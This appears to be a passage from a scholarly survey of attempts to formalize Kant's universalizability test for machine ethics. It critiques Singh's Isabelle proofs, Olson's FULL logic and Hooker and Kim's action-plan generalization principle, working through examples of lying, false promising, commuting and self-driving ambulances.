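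The definition also removes the difference between lies and jokes. Both proofs assume that the maxim is well-formed for every person, which implies that its circumstances always hold, its goal is never achieved and nobody ever does its act. Isabelle treats propositions as equal if they are true at the same worlds, just as it treated Diekmann's theft of 5 and a gift of −5 as equal. Only one maxim therefore meets the assumption, so any lie and any joke that both meet it are the same maxim, and no definition of lying or joking could make one prohibited and the other permissible.

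### The proof against lying, line by line

Singh says one advantage of Isabelle is that it can list the facts a proof uses. The printed proof about lying has three steps, each listed with the assumptions it relies on.

| Step | What it establishes | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If everyone wills the maxim at every world, the goal is false wherever the circumstances hold | Assumptions 1, 2 and 5 |
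| 2 | The maxim is not universalizable | Assumptions 1 and 2 |
| 3 | The maxim is prohibited | The axiom and assumption 2 |

Step 1 cites neither the definition of a lie (assumption 3) nor the convention of trust (assumption 4), because assumption 2 already makes the liar's goal false everywhere. The convention of trust should be used in this step to show that if everyone lies, nobody is believed, and the liar's goal therefore fails. Step 2 requires only the fact that nobody wills a well-formed maxim.

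Isabelle correctly accepts the proof, since the conclusion follows from the premises. But the proof does not need assumptions 3 and 4. Without them, the same three steps would prove that any maxim meeting assumption 2 is prohibited. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the system understands what is wrong with lying, and the proof does not use the convention of trust, which the paper presents as the argument's deepest assumption.

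### Where the permissions come from

The proofs of permissibility are harder to explain, because Singh's axiom can only be used to prove prohibitions, and it has no counterpart that permits a maxim which passes the test. Unless a system has default rules, failing to prove that a maxim is prohibited doesn't prove that it is permitted.

The one-line proof that joking is permissible cites assumptions 1, 2 and 3 but not the axiom, and none of those assumptions mentions obligation. Premises without moral terms can yield such a permission only if they contradict each other, or if "permissible" is defined so that it holds automatically. The paper doesn't print its definition of a joke, but a contradiction is likely. The obvious definition of "the goal does not require belief" is that at some world the goal is achieved although nobody believes the falsehood. With that definition, no maxim can meet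 both this assumption and assumption 2, which makes the goal false at every world, so any conclusion follows from them.

The axiom gives a second reason for doubt. The joke is well-formed, so the axiom prohibits it by the same steps as for the lie. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", Isabelle could therefore prove from this lemma's assumptions both that the joke is permissible and that it is prohibited.

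The proof about the murderer cites only its assumptions 1 and 6, that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door. It doesn't use the assumption that Anna's own maxim is well-formed. According to a comment beside the proof, the common-sense assumptions go unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar. That would explain why a prohibition can't be proved from them, but not where the permission comes from. The two cited assumptions may also contradict each other. For example, if the act in the murderer's maxim were coming to the door, assumption 1 would mean that he is never there, and assumption 6 would mean that he always is. The paper doesn't print his maxim, so this is a guess.

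The opposite verdict follows in one more line. Anna's maxim is well-formed by assumption 2, so it is not universalizable and the axiom prohibits it. As printed, neither proof supports the claim that the act is permissible.

### Which test results hold up

On the plain reading of "prohibited", we can work out exactly how much the printed axiom adds to the base logic. One well-formed maxim has circumstances that always hold and an act that Anna never does. Applied to this maxim, the axiom makes "Anna doesn't do the act", which is true at every world, obligatory in the context of all worlds.

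But in Carmo and Jones's logic, this already follows from three of the conditions that Benzmüller and colleagues list, as long as anything is obligatory in any context. Suppose it is obligatory in some context that Anna helps Ben. Then the set of worlds in that context where she helps him is also obligatory there, and it remains obligatory in the narrower context containing only those worlds. The condition for widening a context then makes the set of all worlds obligatory in the context of all worlds. The printed axiom therefore adds only that something is obligatory in some context.

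The first test result still holds because the base logic has models in which nothing is obligatory, but the next three results do not hold. When the base logic fails one of these three tests, there is a counterexample, such as a model where Anna has a duty to lie and a duty not to lie. Any such model contains at least one obligation, so the printed axiom is also true in it, and adding the axiom does not rule out the counterexample. The three tests that require prohibitions pass for well-formed maxims, but a test that required the system to prohibit honest promises would also pass.

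The paper reports that Singh's system passes all eight tests, so her code probably contains something the paper doesn't print. She mentions adding "logical background" to simplify proofs, and her definition of "prohibited" may differ from the plain one. She may also have restricted some tests to well-formed maxims. In that case, the tests about obligations would pass trivially, because nobody ever does the act of a well-formed maxim and the logic allows no duty to do the impossible. Her code is public, so someone could check whether it has the same problem by replacing the lie in the first proof with an honest promise.

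### Repairing the test

Singh explains well-formedness as the requirement that the circumstances not contain the act or the goal. To express this, the negations have to go outside the quantifier over worlds:

◇(C ∧ ¬G) ∧ ◇(C ∧ ¬A(s)).

The circumstances can then hold without the goal or without the act, but the act and the goal are no longer impossible. This change is not enough by itself, because if willing a maxim means following it at every world, the second half of the new formula still implies that Anna doesn't will it. The test therefore has to evaluate each world separately and check what happens at those where everyone follows the maxim.

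The test should also ignore worlds where the circumstances don't hold. In a world where nobody is short of money, everyone counts as willing the maxim of false promising. If Anna inherits money in that world, she achieves her goal even though everyone "wills" the maxim, so the maxim would pass. Singh assumes that the circumstances hold everywhere and calls this a technical detail, but once the definitions are repaired, the verdict depends on this assumption or an equivalent one.

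With these changes, a maxim is not universalizable if

□(C ∧ ∀p A(p) → ¬G),

or: at every world where the circumstances hold and everyone does the act, the goal fails. This is the practical reading of Kant's test.

The argument against lying now works as Singh describes it. In any world where the circumstances hold and everyone tells the lie, nobody believes it, by the convention of trust. The goal requires somebody to believe the lie, so the goal is not achieved. The proof needs both the definition of a lie and the convention of trust.

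The convention of trust still does not cover Anna's false promise, because it applies when everyone utters the same false statement, such as "Ben is not at home". Anna's promise amounts to "Anna will repay" and Carl's to "Carl will repay", which are different statements. The assumption would have to cover a kind of statement with a blank for the speaker, like the act in a maxim.

The repaired test gives no verdict on jokes until someone adds the fact that people are still amused in some world where everyone tells the joke, and a rule that a well-formed maxim is permissible if it passes the test. Both additions are reasonable, and with them the system would reach Korsgaard's conclusion for the same reason she does.

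In the murderer case, suppose that Carl announces his purpose, so that he always believes Anna knows there is a murderer at her door. If everyone lies to murderers, he believes that she will lie (assumption 5). He then doesn't believe her when she says that Ben is out (assumption 4), so Ben is not protected (assumption 3). Her maxim fails, and the proof uses all three everyday facts that Singh's own proof leaves out. Korsgaard accepts that her defence of the lie doesn't cover a murderer who announces himself, and thinks the right response to him is to refuse to answer.

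If Carl instead believes that Anna takes him for an ordinary visitor, assumption 5 no longer applies and there is no prohibition. Proving that the lie is permissible also requires assuming that Carl believes her and that his belief keeps Ben safe, because assumption 3 makes Carl's belief necessary for Ben's safety but not sufficient.

The repaired test still has trouble with killing. Singh returns to Korsgaard's example of a mother who kills her crying child in order to sleep. Singh argues that if all mothers killed loud children, this mother couldn't be secure in her own life, because her mother could have killed her as an infant. But the test prohibits a maxim only if the goal fails in every world where everyone acts on it. A mother who was a quiet baby survives in such a world and gets her sleep, so the maxim passes. Prohibiting it requires either adding security to the goal, as Korsgaard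 does when her murderer wants to hold the job securely, or counting a risk of failure as a failure.

### Keeping the goal in the verdict

The repaired test still needs a suitable definition of "prohibited". The plain definition, O{¬A(s)|C}, includes the act and the circumstances but not the goal. A bad goal therefore makes the act prohibited for everyone who does it in those circumstances, including people with good goals.

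Suppose that Anna is thirsty and drinks in order to be the only person who drinks. Her goal fails if everyone does the same, so the repaired axiom gives her a duty not to drink when thirsty. Now suppose that she abstains in order to be the only person who abstains. This goal also fails if everyone does the same, so she has a duty to drink. The axiom therefore gives her two opposite duties, even though both maxims are well-formed and each could work if she alone acted on it. The same conflict arises for almost any act if the goals require being the exception.

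The verdict has to apply to the whole maxim, so that drinking in order to be the only one who drinks is prohibited but drinking to quench one's thirst is not. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Taylor Olson applies "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" to pairs of an act and a purpose. Olson leaves out the circumstances because agents can tailor them to pass the test, a problem Singh acknowledges with her example of a liar who makes an exception for people named John Doe. Olson also replaces Singh's match between willing and goal with the causal law that the act brings about the purpose. An agent who wills a false promise is committed to this law, but if she also wills that everyone make such promises, she is committed to denying it.

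## Willing an end and willing a universal law: contradictions inside the will

Singh's axiom compares whether an agent follows her maxim with whether her goal comes about, both of which are facts about the world. Taylor Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, from April 2026, instead compares two things the agent wills. The idea goes back to Kant's remark that whoever wills an end also wills the means. As Korsgaard explains it, Anna can wish for money without committing herself to anything, but if she wills to get it, she regards herself as the cause that will bring it about. This requires her to rely on some causal connection between an act of hers and getting the money. If she wills the end and rejects every means to it, she both wills and does not will the same thing, which Korsgaard considers as strict a contradiction as one between beliefs.

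In Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), rules about rational agents and a few background facts together imply this kind of conflict between Anna's maxim and its universal law.

### The language and its rules

FULL adds four expressions to ordinary quantifiers:

- **Does(anna, falsePromise(ben))** means that Anna makes Ben a false promise.
- **Causes(φ, ψ)** means that φ brings about ψ. Olson treats such causal laws as defeasible, so they can have exceptions.
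- **Wills(anna, φ)** means that Anna wills that φ be the case.
- **For(φ, ψ)** means doing φ for the purpose ψ. This is the form of a maxim.

Each variable ranges over one sort of thing, such as agents, jobs or promises. False promises are a sub-sort of promises, so whatever holds for all promises also holds for false ones.

The rules R1 to R6 describe a rational agent. Olson's three main proofs never cite R1, and they use the others as follows.

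| Rule | How the proofs use it |
|---|---|
| R2 | If Anna wills that φ be false, she does not will φ. |
| R3 | If Anna wills φ, and ψ follows from φ and the background facts, she wills ψ. |
| R4′ | If Anna wills anything at all, she is alive. |
| R5, R6 | If Anna does φ for the purpose ψ, then φ causes ψ. (The first proof cites R6 for this step, the second R5.) |

R3 makes "wills" much broader than the everyday word. If Anna wills to drive to work, and driving wears out her tyres, then she also wills the wear. "Is committed to" would be a closer translation.

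Write M for a maxim, UL(M) for its universal law and Γ for the background facts. Acting on M is permissible, Perm(M), if and only if no contradiction follows from Γ together with

Wills(anna, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(anna, M).

"Impermissible", Imp(M), means not permissible. An act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

### From a maxim to a law

Suppose that Anna wants the money for a trip, as Olson's borrower does. Her maxim is

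For(Does(anna, falsePromise(ben)), Money(anna)).

To universalize it, Olson replaces the names with quantified variables and turns the purpose into a condition:

∀x (Wills(x, Money(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y))).

Under the universal law, everyone who wills to have the money makes a false promise to someone. The law applies to rich travellers too, because Olson's maxims do not include circumstances such as being unable to repay.

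Ben's name becomes "someone" here, but in Olson's murder example the victim's name becomes "every rival". The difference is that the victim also appears in the murderer's purpose, which is to be hired over him. All three of Olson's examples fit a procedure that uses ∀ for names in the purpose and ∃ for names that appear only in the act.

### The proof against false promising

The proof uses three background facts, given here with shortened names:

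- **B1.** ∃x (x ≠ anna ∧ Wills(x, Money(x))). Someone else also wills to have money for a trip.
- **B2.** ∀x ∀y (Causes(Does(x, promise(y)), Money(x)) → Believes(y)). A promise gets someone the money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3.** ∀y (Believes(y) → ∀u ∀v ¬Does(u, falsePromise(v))). People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs:

1. Anna wills the universal law.
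2. By B1, the law applies to at least one other person, who therefore makes a false promise. By R3, Anna wills that someone does.
3. By B3, nobody believes promises in such a world. By R3, Anna wills this too.
4. By B2, promises no longer get anyone the money. This includes Anna's false promise to Ben, so she wills that it not cause her to have the money.
5. By R2, she does not will that it cause her to have the money.
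6. But Anna also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise cause her to have the money.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. The proof uses all three background facts, whereas Singh's printed proof never uses its premise about trust. Olson's main aim is to keep moral terms out of these facts, and none of the three contains one. The facts are about money and belief, and the software is given no list of wrong acts.

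### Murder, refusing help and two kinds of duty

In Olson's second proof, a candidate murders a rival to be hired over him and hold the job securely. The background facts are that this works only for people whom nobody else murders, and that somebody wants to be hired over the murderer. Under the universal law, that person murders her. She therefore wills that her crime not get her a secure job, while her maxim commits her to the crime getting her one.

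The proof depends on including security in the purpose. Korsgaard defends this by arguing that staying alive is a condition of having the job, so the test does not rely on some other wish the murderer happens to have. If it did, applying it would require knowing what else each person wants, and it could give different people different verdicts.

The third maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wills to have leisure and that people are alive only if someone else helps them. If everyone who wills to have leisure helps nobody, then nobody helps Anna, and she wills that she not be alive. But by R4′ she can't will anything unless she is alive, so she also wills that she be alive.

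Olson sorts duties by where the conflict occurs. In a contradiction in conception, the agent wills both that her act cause her purpose and that it not do so. False promising and murder fail this way, so avoiding them is a perfect duty. In a contradiction in the will, she wills both a fact that all willing requires and its opposite. Refusing help fails this way, so helping is an imperfect duty. Korsgaard similarly distinguishes defeating the purpose in the maxim from defeating a purpose essential to the will, such as its freedom to adopt new ends.

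However, the printed definitions do not distinguish the two kinds of contradiction. They require only that the conflicting pair can be derived, and in standard logic anything can be derived from a contradiction. From the contradiction between lines 5 and 6, one can also derive that Anna wills to be alive and wills not to be alive. False promising then also counts as a contradiction in the will, and refusing help as a contradiction in conception. To separate the two, a program would have to check how each proof derives its conflicting pair and exclude proofs that use this rule.

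Even then, the classification can change when someone adds an obvious fact. Suppose Γ includes the fact that people get leisure from refusing help only if they are alive. Anna has willed that she not be alive, so she also wills that she not get leisure from refusing help. This is a contradiction in conception, so refusing help now breaches a perfect duty.

The proof about help also depends on its other assumptions. If even one person doesn't care about leisure, the universal law leaves that person free to help everybody, so Anna stays alive and the contradiction disappears. The formulas also have no dates, and the proof works only because the universal law rules out past help as well. Olson notes that people need help only at some times, as infants do. Anna already had her parents' care, so she would still be alive today if everyone stopped helping tomorrow.

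### An honest promise in a world with one liar

B3 is far too strong. Suppose Carl once made Eve a false promise, and Γ records this. Anna now wants to borrow from Ben and intends to repay him. By B3, Carl's lie means that nobody believes any promise, so by B2 no promise gets anyone the money. R3 commits Anna to all of this, while her maxim commits her to her honest promise getting her the money. It follows, without using the universal law, that the honest promise is impermissible and that Anna has a perfect duty not to make it for this purpose.

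Olson's test requires a consistent Γ, but Γ becomes inconsistent if it also includes the fact that Ben believed a promise last week. In the real world, people make false promises and lenders still believe others, so no accurate description of the world can include B3.

B3 also creates a problem for the original proof. If willing to act on a maxim includes willing the act, then Anna's own false promise is enough to destroy all trust, and her plan contradicts itself before anyone universalizes it. On Korsgaard's account, however, the plan works for one person because other people's honesty makes the lie believable.

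Korsgaard observes that a practice can survive some violations of its rules, but not universal violation. A weaker fact would reflect this: if some people need money and all of them lie, nobody believes them. One liar would then make no difference, but Anna's false promise would still fail under the universal law. "Most" would be more realistic than "all", and Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most" because promising survives occasional breaches.

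R3 has a more general problem that a weaker B3 doesn't solve. Suppose Anna drinks tea to quench her thirst, and Γ records that Carl is thirsty too but drinks only water. Under Anna's universal law, everyone who wants to quench their thirst drinks tea. Carl is a counterexample, so Γ entails that the law is false. R3 therefore commits Anna to the law's falsity while she wills the law, which makes drinking tea impermissible. The same happens to any maxim if Γ records one person who has the purpose but doesn't do the act.

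Olson's proofs avoid this because each lists only two or three general facts. A working system would have to restrict R3 to facts that would remain true in the universalized world, such as "Lenders don't trust people who always lie", and exclude facts like "Carl drinks only water". FULL has no rule for separating the two kinds, so a person or another program has to do it.

### The early commuter

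Suppose Anna leaves for work at seven to avoid traffic. Suppose also that all drivers want to avoid traffic, and that leaving at seven achieves this only if somebody leaves at another time. Under her universal law, every driver leaves at seven. She therefore wills that leaving at seven not help her avoid traffic, while her maxim commits her to its helping. FULL forbids her to leave at seven for this purpose, by a proof of the same form as the one against false promising.

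Philosophers call it a false negative when a permissible maxim fails the test. Wieland (2024) discusses several examples in *Kantian Free Riding*, including playing tennis on Sunday morning because the courts are empty and going to the cinema at six because the crowds come at eight. Allen Wood thinks cases like these refute Korsgaard's reading. Many innocent acts succeed only because most people don't do them, and Wood argues that condemning free riders requires a separate moral principle that everyone ought to follow.

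One response, which McCarty proposes in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015), is to reword the maxim, for example by adding conditions. McCarty argues that this doesn't let bad maxims pass elsewhere. The maxim "I will leave at seven if most others don't" does pass. But Wieland shows that a free rider can use the same kind of condition. A thousand fishers have to clean a polluted lake, and one decides to skip the work only if enough others do it. On Wieland's account, enough people would still clean the lake if everyone followed this maxim, so it passes although it is unfair.

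Wieland proposes making the maxim conditional on what others prefer instead of what they do. An innocent commuter leaves at seven unless too many others would also like to, and if everyone did this, the road would stay clear. A free rider skips cleaning the lake whether or not the others would prefer to skip it too, and if everyone did that, the lake would stay polluted. Wieland accepts that a tennis player who would insist on playing on Sunday morning regardless of what others want also fails the test, because she is indifferent to them. Most people would judge her less strictly, but the test does separate the ordinary commuter from the free rider.

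FULL can express part of this proposal, since Wills(x, Does(x, leaveAtSeven)) represents a preference. But the act in a maxim has to be a Does formula, which can't include an "unless" condition, and "too many" requires a quantifier that Olson has not yet added. For now, the commuter's maxim can only be written in FULL without its condition, and that version is forbidden.

### A duty to help for the sake of leisure

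From the ban on refusing help, Olson derives a duty to help someone:

Obl(For(∃x Does(anna, help(x)), Leisure(anna))).

The definition of obligation negates the act but keeps the purpose, so Anna's duty is to help someone in order to have time for leisure. Few people would recognize this as the duty of beneficence. Helping usually takes time away from leisure, and if Γ includes the fact that helping people doesn't give Anna leisure, the dutiful maxim contradicts itself by R3 and R6. Helping for leisure is then impermissible too, and the same definition makes it obligatory, for the same purpose, to refuse to help.

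Changing the purpose would not be enough to get a duty from the ban. *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations* argues that a ban on one maxim never creates a duty to adopt its opposite, because a person can adopt neither maxim. Adopting the maxim of driving into pedestrians is impermissible, but it would be absurd to say Neanderthals had a duty to adopt some maxim about cars. Likewise, Anna can obey the ban on refusing to help others for the sake of leisure without helping anyone. She can refuse in order to save money, or never think about other people's needs.

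According to the paper, limiting the duty to people who are considering whether to help would not make any particular maxim obligatory, because they could still choose among many permissible ones, such as helping at a local soup kitchen at weekends or only when it is short of staff. Olson's formula is less specific than these maxims, since it requires only that Anna help someone at some point, but she must still do so for a particular purpose.

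### Why permission is harder to prove

A program can prove a maxim impermissible by finding one contradiction. If a contradiction can be derived, the program will eventually find it by checking all possible proofs in order of length. To prove a maxim permissible, the program has to show that no proof of a contradiction exists. Searching can't establish this, because however many proofs the program has checked, the next one might derive a contradiction.

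No cleverer method works in every case either. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order sentence is valid, meaning true in every possible situation. FULL contains first-order logic, so it inherits the problem. Take any first-order sentence S that has nothing to do with Anna, and let the only background fact be

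S → ¬Causes(Does(anna, drink), Quenched(anna)).

If S is valid, drinking doesn't quench her thirst, so the maxim of drinking for that purpose is contradictory; otherwise the maxim is harmless. A program that could always tell whether the maxim is permissible could therefore tell whether any S is valid, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes the same obstacle in default logic, whose rules depend on consistency checks that no general procedure can carry out.

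A model finder such as Nitpick can still handle many individual cases by showing that the premises are consistent. This requires a definition of truth in a model, but Olson gives only rules of proof for FULL and leaves the models for later work. Olson's three main theorems are all prohibitions. Olson also says that FULL would permit a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, but supports this with an informal argument instead of a proof. A developer could also fix a finite list of people and acts and simplify the language until every case can be checked, but the verdicts would hold only for that list.

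Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if it is not provably permissible. The Stanford entry illustrates this kind of reasoning with a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database and concludes that there is none. In FULL, the default supplies the last step of each proof. Finding a contradiction shows only that "permissible" cannot be proved, and "not permissible" then follows by the default.

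Forbidding by default doesn't make permissions easier to find. Suppose a program searches for contradictions for one minute and then applies the default. If it finds one, it reports that the maxim is impermissible. If it doesn't, it still hasn't proved the maxim permissible, so it gives the same report. Without some other way to prove consistency, the program forbids everything. Worse, if it can't settle either "rest in order to recover" or "do not rest in order to recover", it forbids both and therefore, by the definition of obligation, makes both obligatory.

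The default gives no protection against missing facts, although it sounds cautious. Without B3 in Γ, no contradiction follows from Anna's false promise, so the lie is permissible by Olson's rule and the default never applies. Adding facts can cancel a permission but never a prohibition, since a contradiction that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. A safer program would report "impermissible" when it finds a contradiction, "permissible on these facts" when it finds a model, and "undecided" otherwise.

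## Reasons for action stated as generally as possible

Olson left circumstances out of maxims in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* because an agent can describe the circumstances so narrowly that the maxim passes the test. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim (2018) keep the circumstances but require agents to state them as generally as their real reasons allow. Hooker and Kim wanted an alternative to Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's system, which learns moral principles from the verdicts of professional ethicists. Ethicists often disagree, and the paper cites evidence that their intuitions are not much better than other people's.

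### Action plans

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) start from the theory that behaviour counts as action only if the person can explain it by giving reasons, even though it also has causes. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups is therefore an action, while the hiccups themselves are not, because nobody hiccups for a reason.

Each action comes with a conditional rule, C ⇒ A, called an action plan, which reads "for reasons C, do A". The arrow means that the agent takes C to be sufficient reason for A, so it differs from the "if" of logic. The reasons must be jointly sufficient, so that she acts whenever all of them apply, and individually necessary, so that she might not act if one were missing. A purpose is included among the reasons rather than stated separately, so wanting a new watch is one of the reasons for stealing it.

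By universalizability, Anna's reasons justify the act for anyone to whom they apply, so they must be consistent with everyone's acting on them. In the notation of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, agent a's plan is generalizable if and only if

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

P(S) means that S is physically possible. ◇ₐ S means that a can rationally believe S, although the diamond stood for possibility in earlier formulas. □ₐ S means that rationality requires a to believe S, so ◇ₐ S is the same as ¬□ₐ ¬S. The whole formula means that a can rationally believe it possible for everyone to have this plan while a's own reasons still apply and a acts on them.

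Kim and colleagues use the symbols of modal logic but give no rules of proof or definition of truth in a model, so a theorem prover cannot run the formula as written. The formula is a template for a question that someone has to answer by other means.

### The stolen watch

Anna walks into a shop and sees watches in an open case, with no guard or camera nearby. She steals one. Her plan consists of two reasons and an act:

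- **C₁(a):** a would like to have an item on display in a shop.
- **C₂(a):** a can get away with stealing it.
- **A(a):** a steals it.

The plan generalizes only if Anna can rationally believe that all three could be true while everyone has the same plan. Many customers would like a watch and could take one unnoticed. If they all did, shops would put the watches under glass and install security systems, and C₂(a) would be false. The plan therefore does not generalize, so it is unethical.

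Here one of the agent's reasons fails, whereas on Korsgaard's practical reading her purpose fails. The verdicts are often the same, including some bad ones. For example, both the formula and Olson's logic forbid the early commuter from leaving at seven to get a clear road.

The formula permits some lies. Hooker and Kim discuss the office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was, although the family was hiding in the same building. They lied to avoid tipping off the police. This would still work if everyone with that reason lied, even if the police believed none of them. But the verdict depends on the workers' exact reason. If they had lied to convince the police and prevent a search, universal lying would have defeated that purpose, and the plan would have failed the test.

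### The late ambulance driver

An ambulance driver is late for an appointment with his boss. He switches on the siren and lights to get through the traffic, although there is no medical emergency. Hooker and Kim compare two statements of his plan:

| | Narrow version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| First reason | I am late for an appointment with my boss. | It is really important to be on time. |
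| Second reason | In this traffic, I will be late unless I use the siren. | I will be late unless I use the siren. |
| Third reason | I can get away with using it without an emergency. | I can get away with using it without an emergency. |
| Generalizable? | Yes | No |

The narrow version passes because its circumstances rarely occur. If every ambulance driver used the siren on such occasions, the city would hardly notice, and each driver could still get away with it. But drivers are often in a hurry for something important, so if they all followed the general version, the city would start monitoring them, and the third reason would be false.

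To find out which version is the driver's real plan, Hooker and Kim consider what he would do in another case. Suppose he is late to collect his children from day care because his engine wouldn't start. If he has no particular reason to use the siren for his boss but not for his children, then his reason was never specifically about his boss. An action plan must be maximal, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. Formally:

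If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

C′ is the narrow set of reasons and C is the general one. Once the driver has the general version as a plan, the narrow version no longer counts as a plan, so he cannot submit it to the test.

The rule excludes narrower versions of the driver's actual plan, but it doesn't determine what that plan is. If a driver is so devoted to his boss that he would use the siren for nobody else, the narrow plan is his actual plan, and it passes. Gensler's golden rule has the same weakness with a sincere masochist. Both tests depend on what is true of the agent, so they block excuses but not unusual motives.

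In a paper for Nerode and Liu's workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker argues that this approach doesn't need nonmonotonic logic to handle exceptions, because the reasons can include whatever circumstances matter, such as a medical emergency. As with Kant's test, the list of exceptions has to be complete.

### Plans that interfere with each other

A second principle protects other people's autonomy. An agent should not adopt a plan if they must rationally believe that it interferes with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. Two plans are compatible if the first agent can rationally believe either that both acts could happen together or that the reasons for them could never apply together.

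For example, Ben starts to cross the street to catch a bus. He plans to cross if no cars are coming, but he has overlooked one, and Anna pulls him back. He can't cross while she is holding him. But his reasons include that no car is coming, and hers include that one is, so their reasons never apply together, and she has coerced him without violating his autonomy.

The principle protects plans but not mere wishes. For example, a patient in a nursing home refuses her medicine and asks the care robot not to tell the staff. The Andersons treat telling them as a violation of her autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because telling them doesn't stop her from doing anything she plans to do. If the staff would respond by confining her to the building, however, the robot may tell them only if she agreed to that policy beforehand.

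A utilitarian principle also applies to the available plans that pass the other two tests. Agents should choose one that they can rationally believe produces the most utility, such as happiness.

### What logic derives and what observation decides

Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, joined Hooker and Kim for the 2021 paper, which divides the work between ethics and observation. They argue that a machine cannot learn what is right just by watching people, because what people do doesn't imply what they ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and soon posted racist and misogynistic messages.

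In this scheme, ethical theory supplies the principles. Substituting the reasons and act of a particular plan into a principle gives a *test proposition*, which must be true for the plan to be ethical. Surveys, observation or machine learning then provide evidence on whether the proposition is true.

Take a self-driving ambulance with this rule:

- **C(a):** an ambulance under a's control can reach its destination sooner by using siren and lights.
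- **A(a):** a directs the ambulance to use siren and lights.

The agent a is the designer of the software. The test proposition is that the designer can rationally believe that sirens would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip, emergency or not. If most drivers would then ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the rule is unethical. In Hooker's 2024 paper, a separate system evaluates the rules offline, so the ambulance doesn't need to run this check.

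Popular opinion can also count as evidence of which rule has the best results. In some places drivers expect others to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and in others this causes accidents. Designers of a self-driving car therefore need to know what local drivers expect, but those expectations alone don't make a rule right.

The division is less clear than it looks, because "can rationally believe" is itself a standard. If a survey found that 60% of drivers would ignore the sirens, it wouldn't show whether the designer could still rationally believe that sirens would save time. That depends on how much evidence rationality requires.

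The phrase "physically possible" causes a bigger problem. No law of physics stops shops from leaving watches on open display, however many people steal them. The test proposition for Anna's theft is therefore true if read literally, and the theft passes. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react, but the answers would show what is likely, not what is physically possible. The test forbids the theft only if P means something like "possible, given how people would respond".

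Their braking example relies on the looser meaning. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard could cause a crash, but they conclude that it doesn't violate the autonomy of the driver behind, because avoiding a crash is possible "even if this is improbable". By that standard, open displays in a world of thieves are possible too. Under the stricter meaning, the theft fails the test, but so do both of the first driver's options when a crash is likely, because braking interferes with the plans of the driver behind and not braking interferes with the pedestrian's. Kim and colleagues could reply that anyone who follows so closely has accepted the risk. Hooker's 2024 version drops the word "physically" but doesn't specify another kind of possibility.

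### Persons and mere means

In a reply, *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, the philosopher Fritz McDonald (2022) argues that a Kantian machine needs the Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. For example, when Anna buys bread from a baker, she uses him as a means, but not merely as a means, because he agrees to the sale and knows what he is agreeing to. A machine applying the formula would have to recognize persons and distinguish these two kinds of use. McDonald thinks both tasks take ethical insight, and that a system lacks this insight if it only gathers facts and applies logical principles.

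Software needs more than perfect recognition of human bodies to identify who is a person in the moral sense. Philosophers have defined persons by their ability to govern themselves by moral rules, by their desires about their own desires, and by their responsiveness to reasons. Peter Singer counts some animals as persons and excludes some human beings.

Kim and colleagues have a partial answer, because their autonomy principle protects any agent with action plans and doesn't use the notion of a person. A machine would therefore have to recognize beings that act for reasons. This criterion is more definite than personhood, but someone still has to judge when it is reasonable to attribute reasons to a being. The principle also does little for infants, who have no plans that others could interfere with, although the utilitarian principle would count their happiness.

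To show that the three principles can permit wrongdoing, McDonald imagines a society where everyone travels in self-driving cars and agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into pedestrians if they are fewer than its occupants. Everyone could follow this policy, it saves lives overall, and everyone has consented. McDonald considers it wrong because it treats the pedestrians merely as a means.

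Hooker and Kim require that people have realistic alternatives to consenting, so their agreement wouldn't count if nobody could get around without such a car. If people did have alternatives, the three principles would allow the policy. But it is doubtful that the car uses the pedestrians at all, since its occupants would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. The example is therefore a weak case against the principles, though it is hard to classify, which supports McDonald's claim that drawing the distinction takes insight.

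Another of McDonald's examples is harder to answer. A buyer freely agrees to let her car keep her locked in unless she is about to do whatever benefits the most people. McDonald objects that this treats her future self merely as a means. The autonomy principle covers only interference with other agents, and her consent removes any objection to what the manufacturer does. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their principles are exhaustive, and an earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), by Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, concedes that they may not be jointly sufficient. But adding a ban on treating people merely as means would require the judgment that McDonald says the method lacks.

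McDonald's other objections are easier to answer. One is that if two guests want the last slice of brie, the autonomy principle seems to forbid either of them to take it. But most guests plan to take it only if they reach the plate first, and they can't both do that. McDonald also points out that the generalization formula allows a policy of never helping others, because a world without help is conceivable. The utilitarian principle would usually forbid that policy, but it would also forbid anything less than the most beneficial act. Finally, McDonald doubted in 2022 that machines could judge what is rational to believe or imagine a world where everyone follows a plan. Language models now answer such questions routinely, so the objection about ethical insight matters more.

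### A machine's true reasons

The generalization formula tests an agent's reasons, but a machine that follows rules someone else wrote has no reasons of its own. Hooker and Kim therefore treat the programmer as the agent and consider whether a person may ethically program a rule into the machine.

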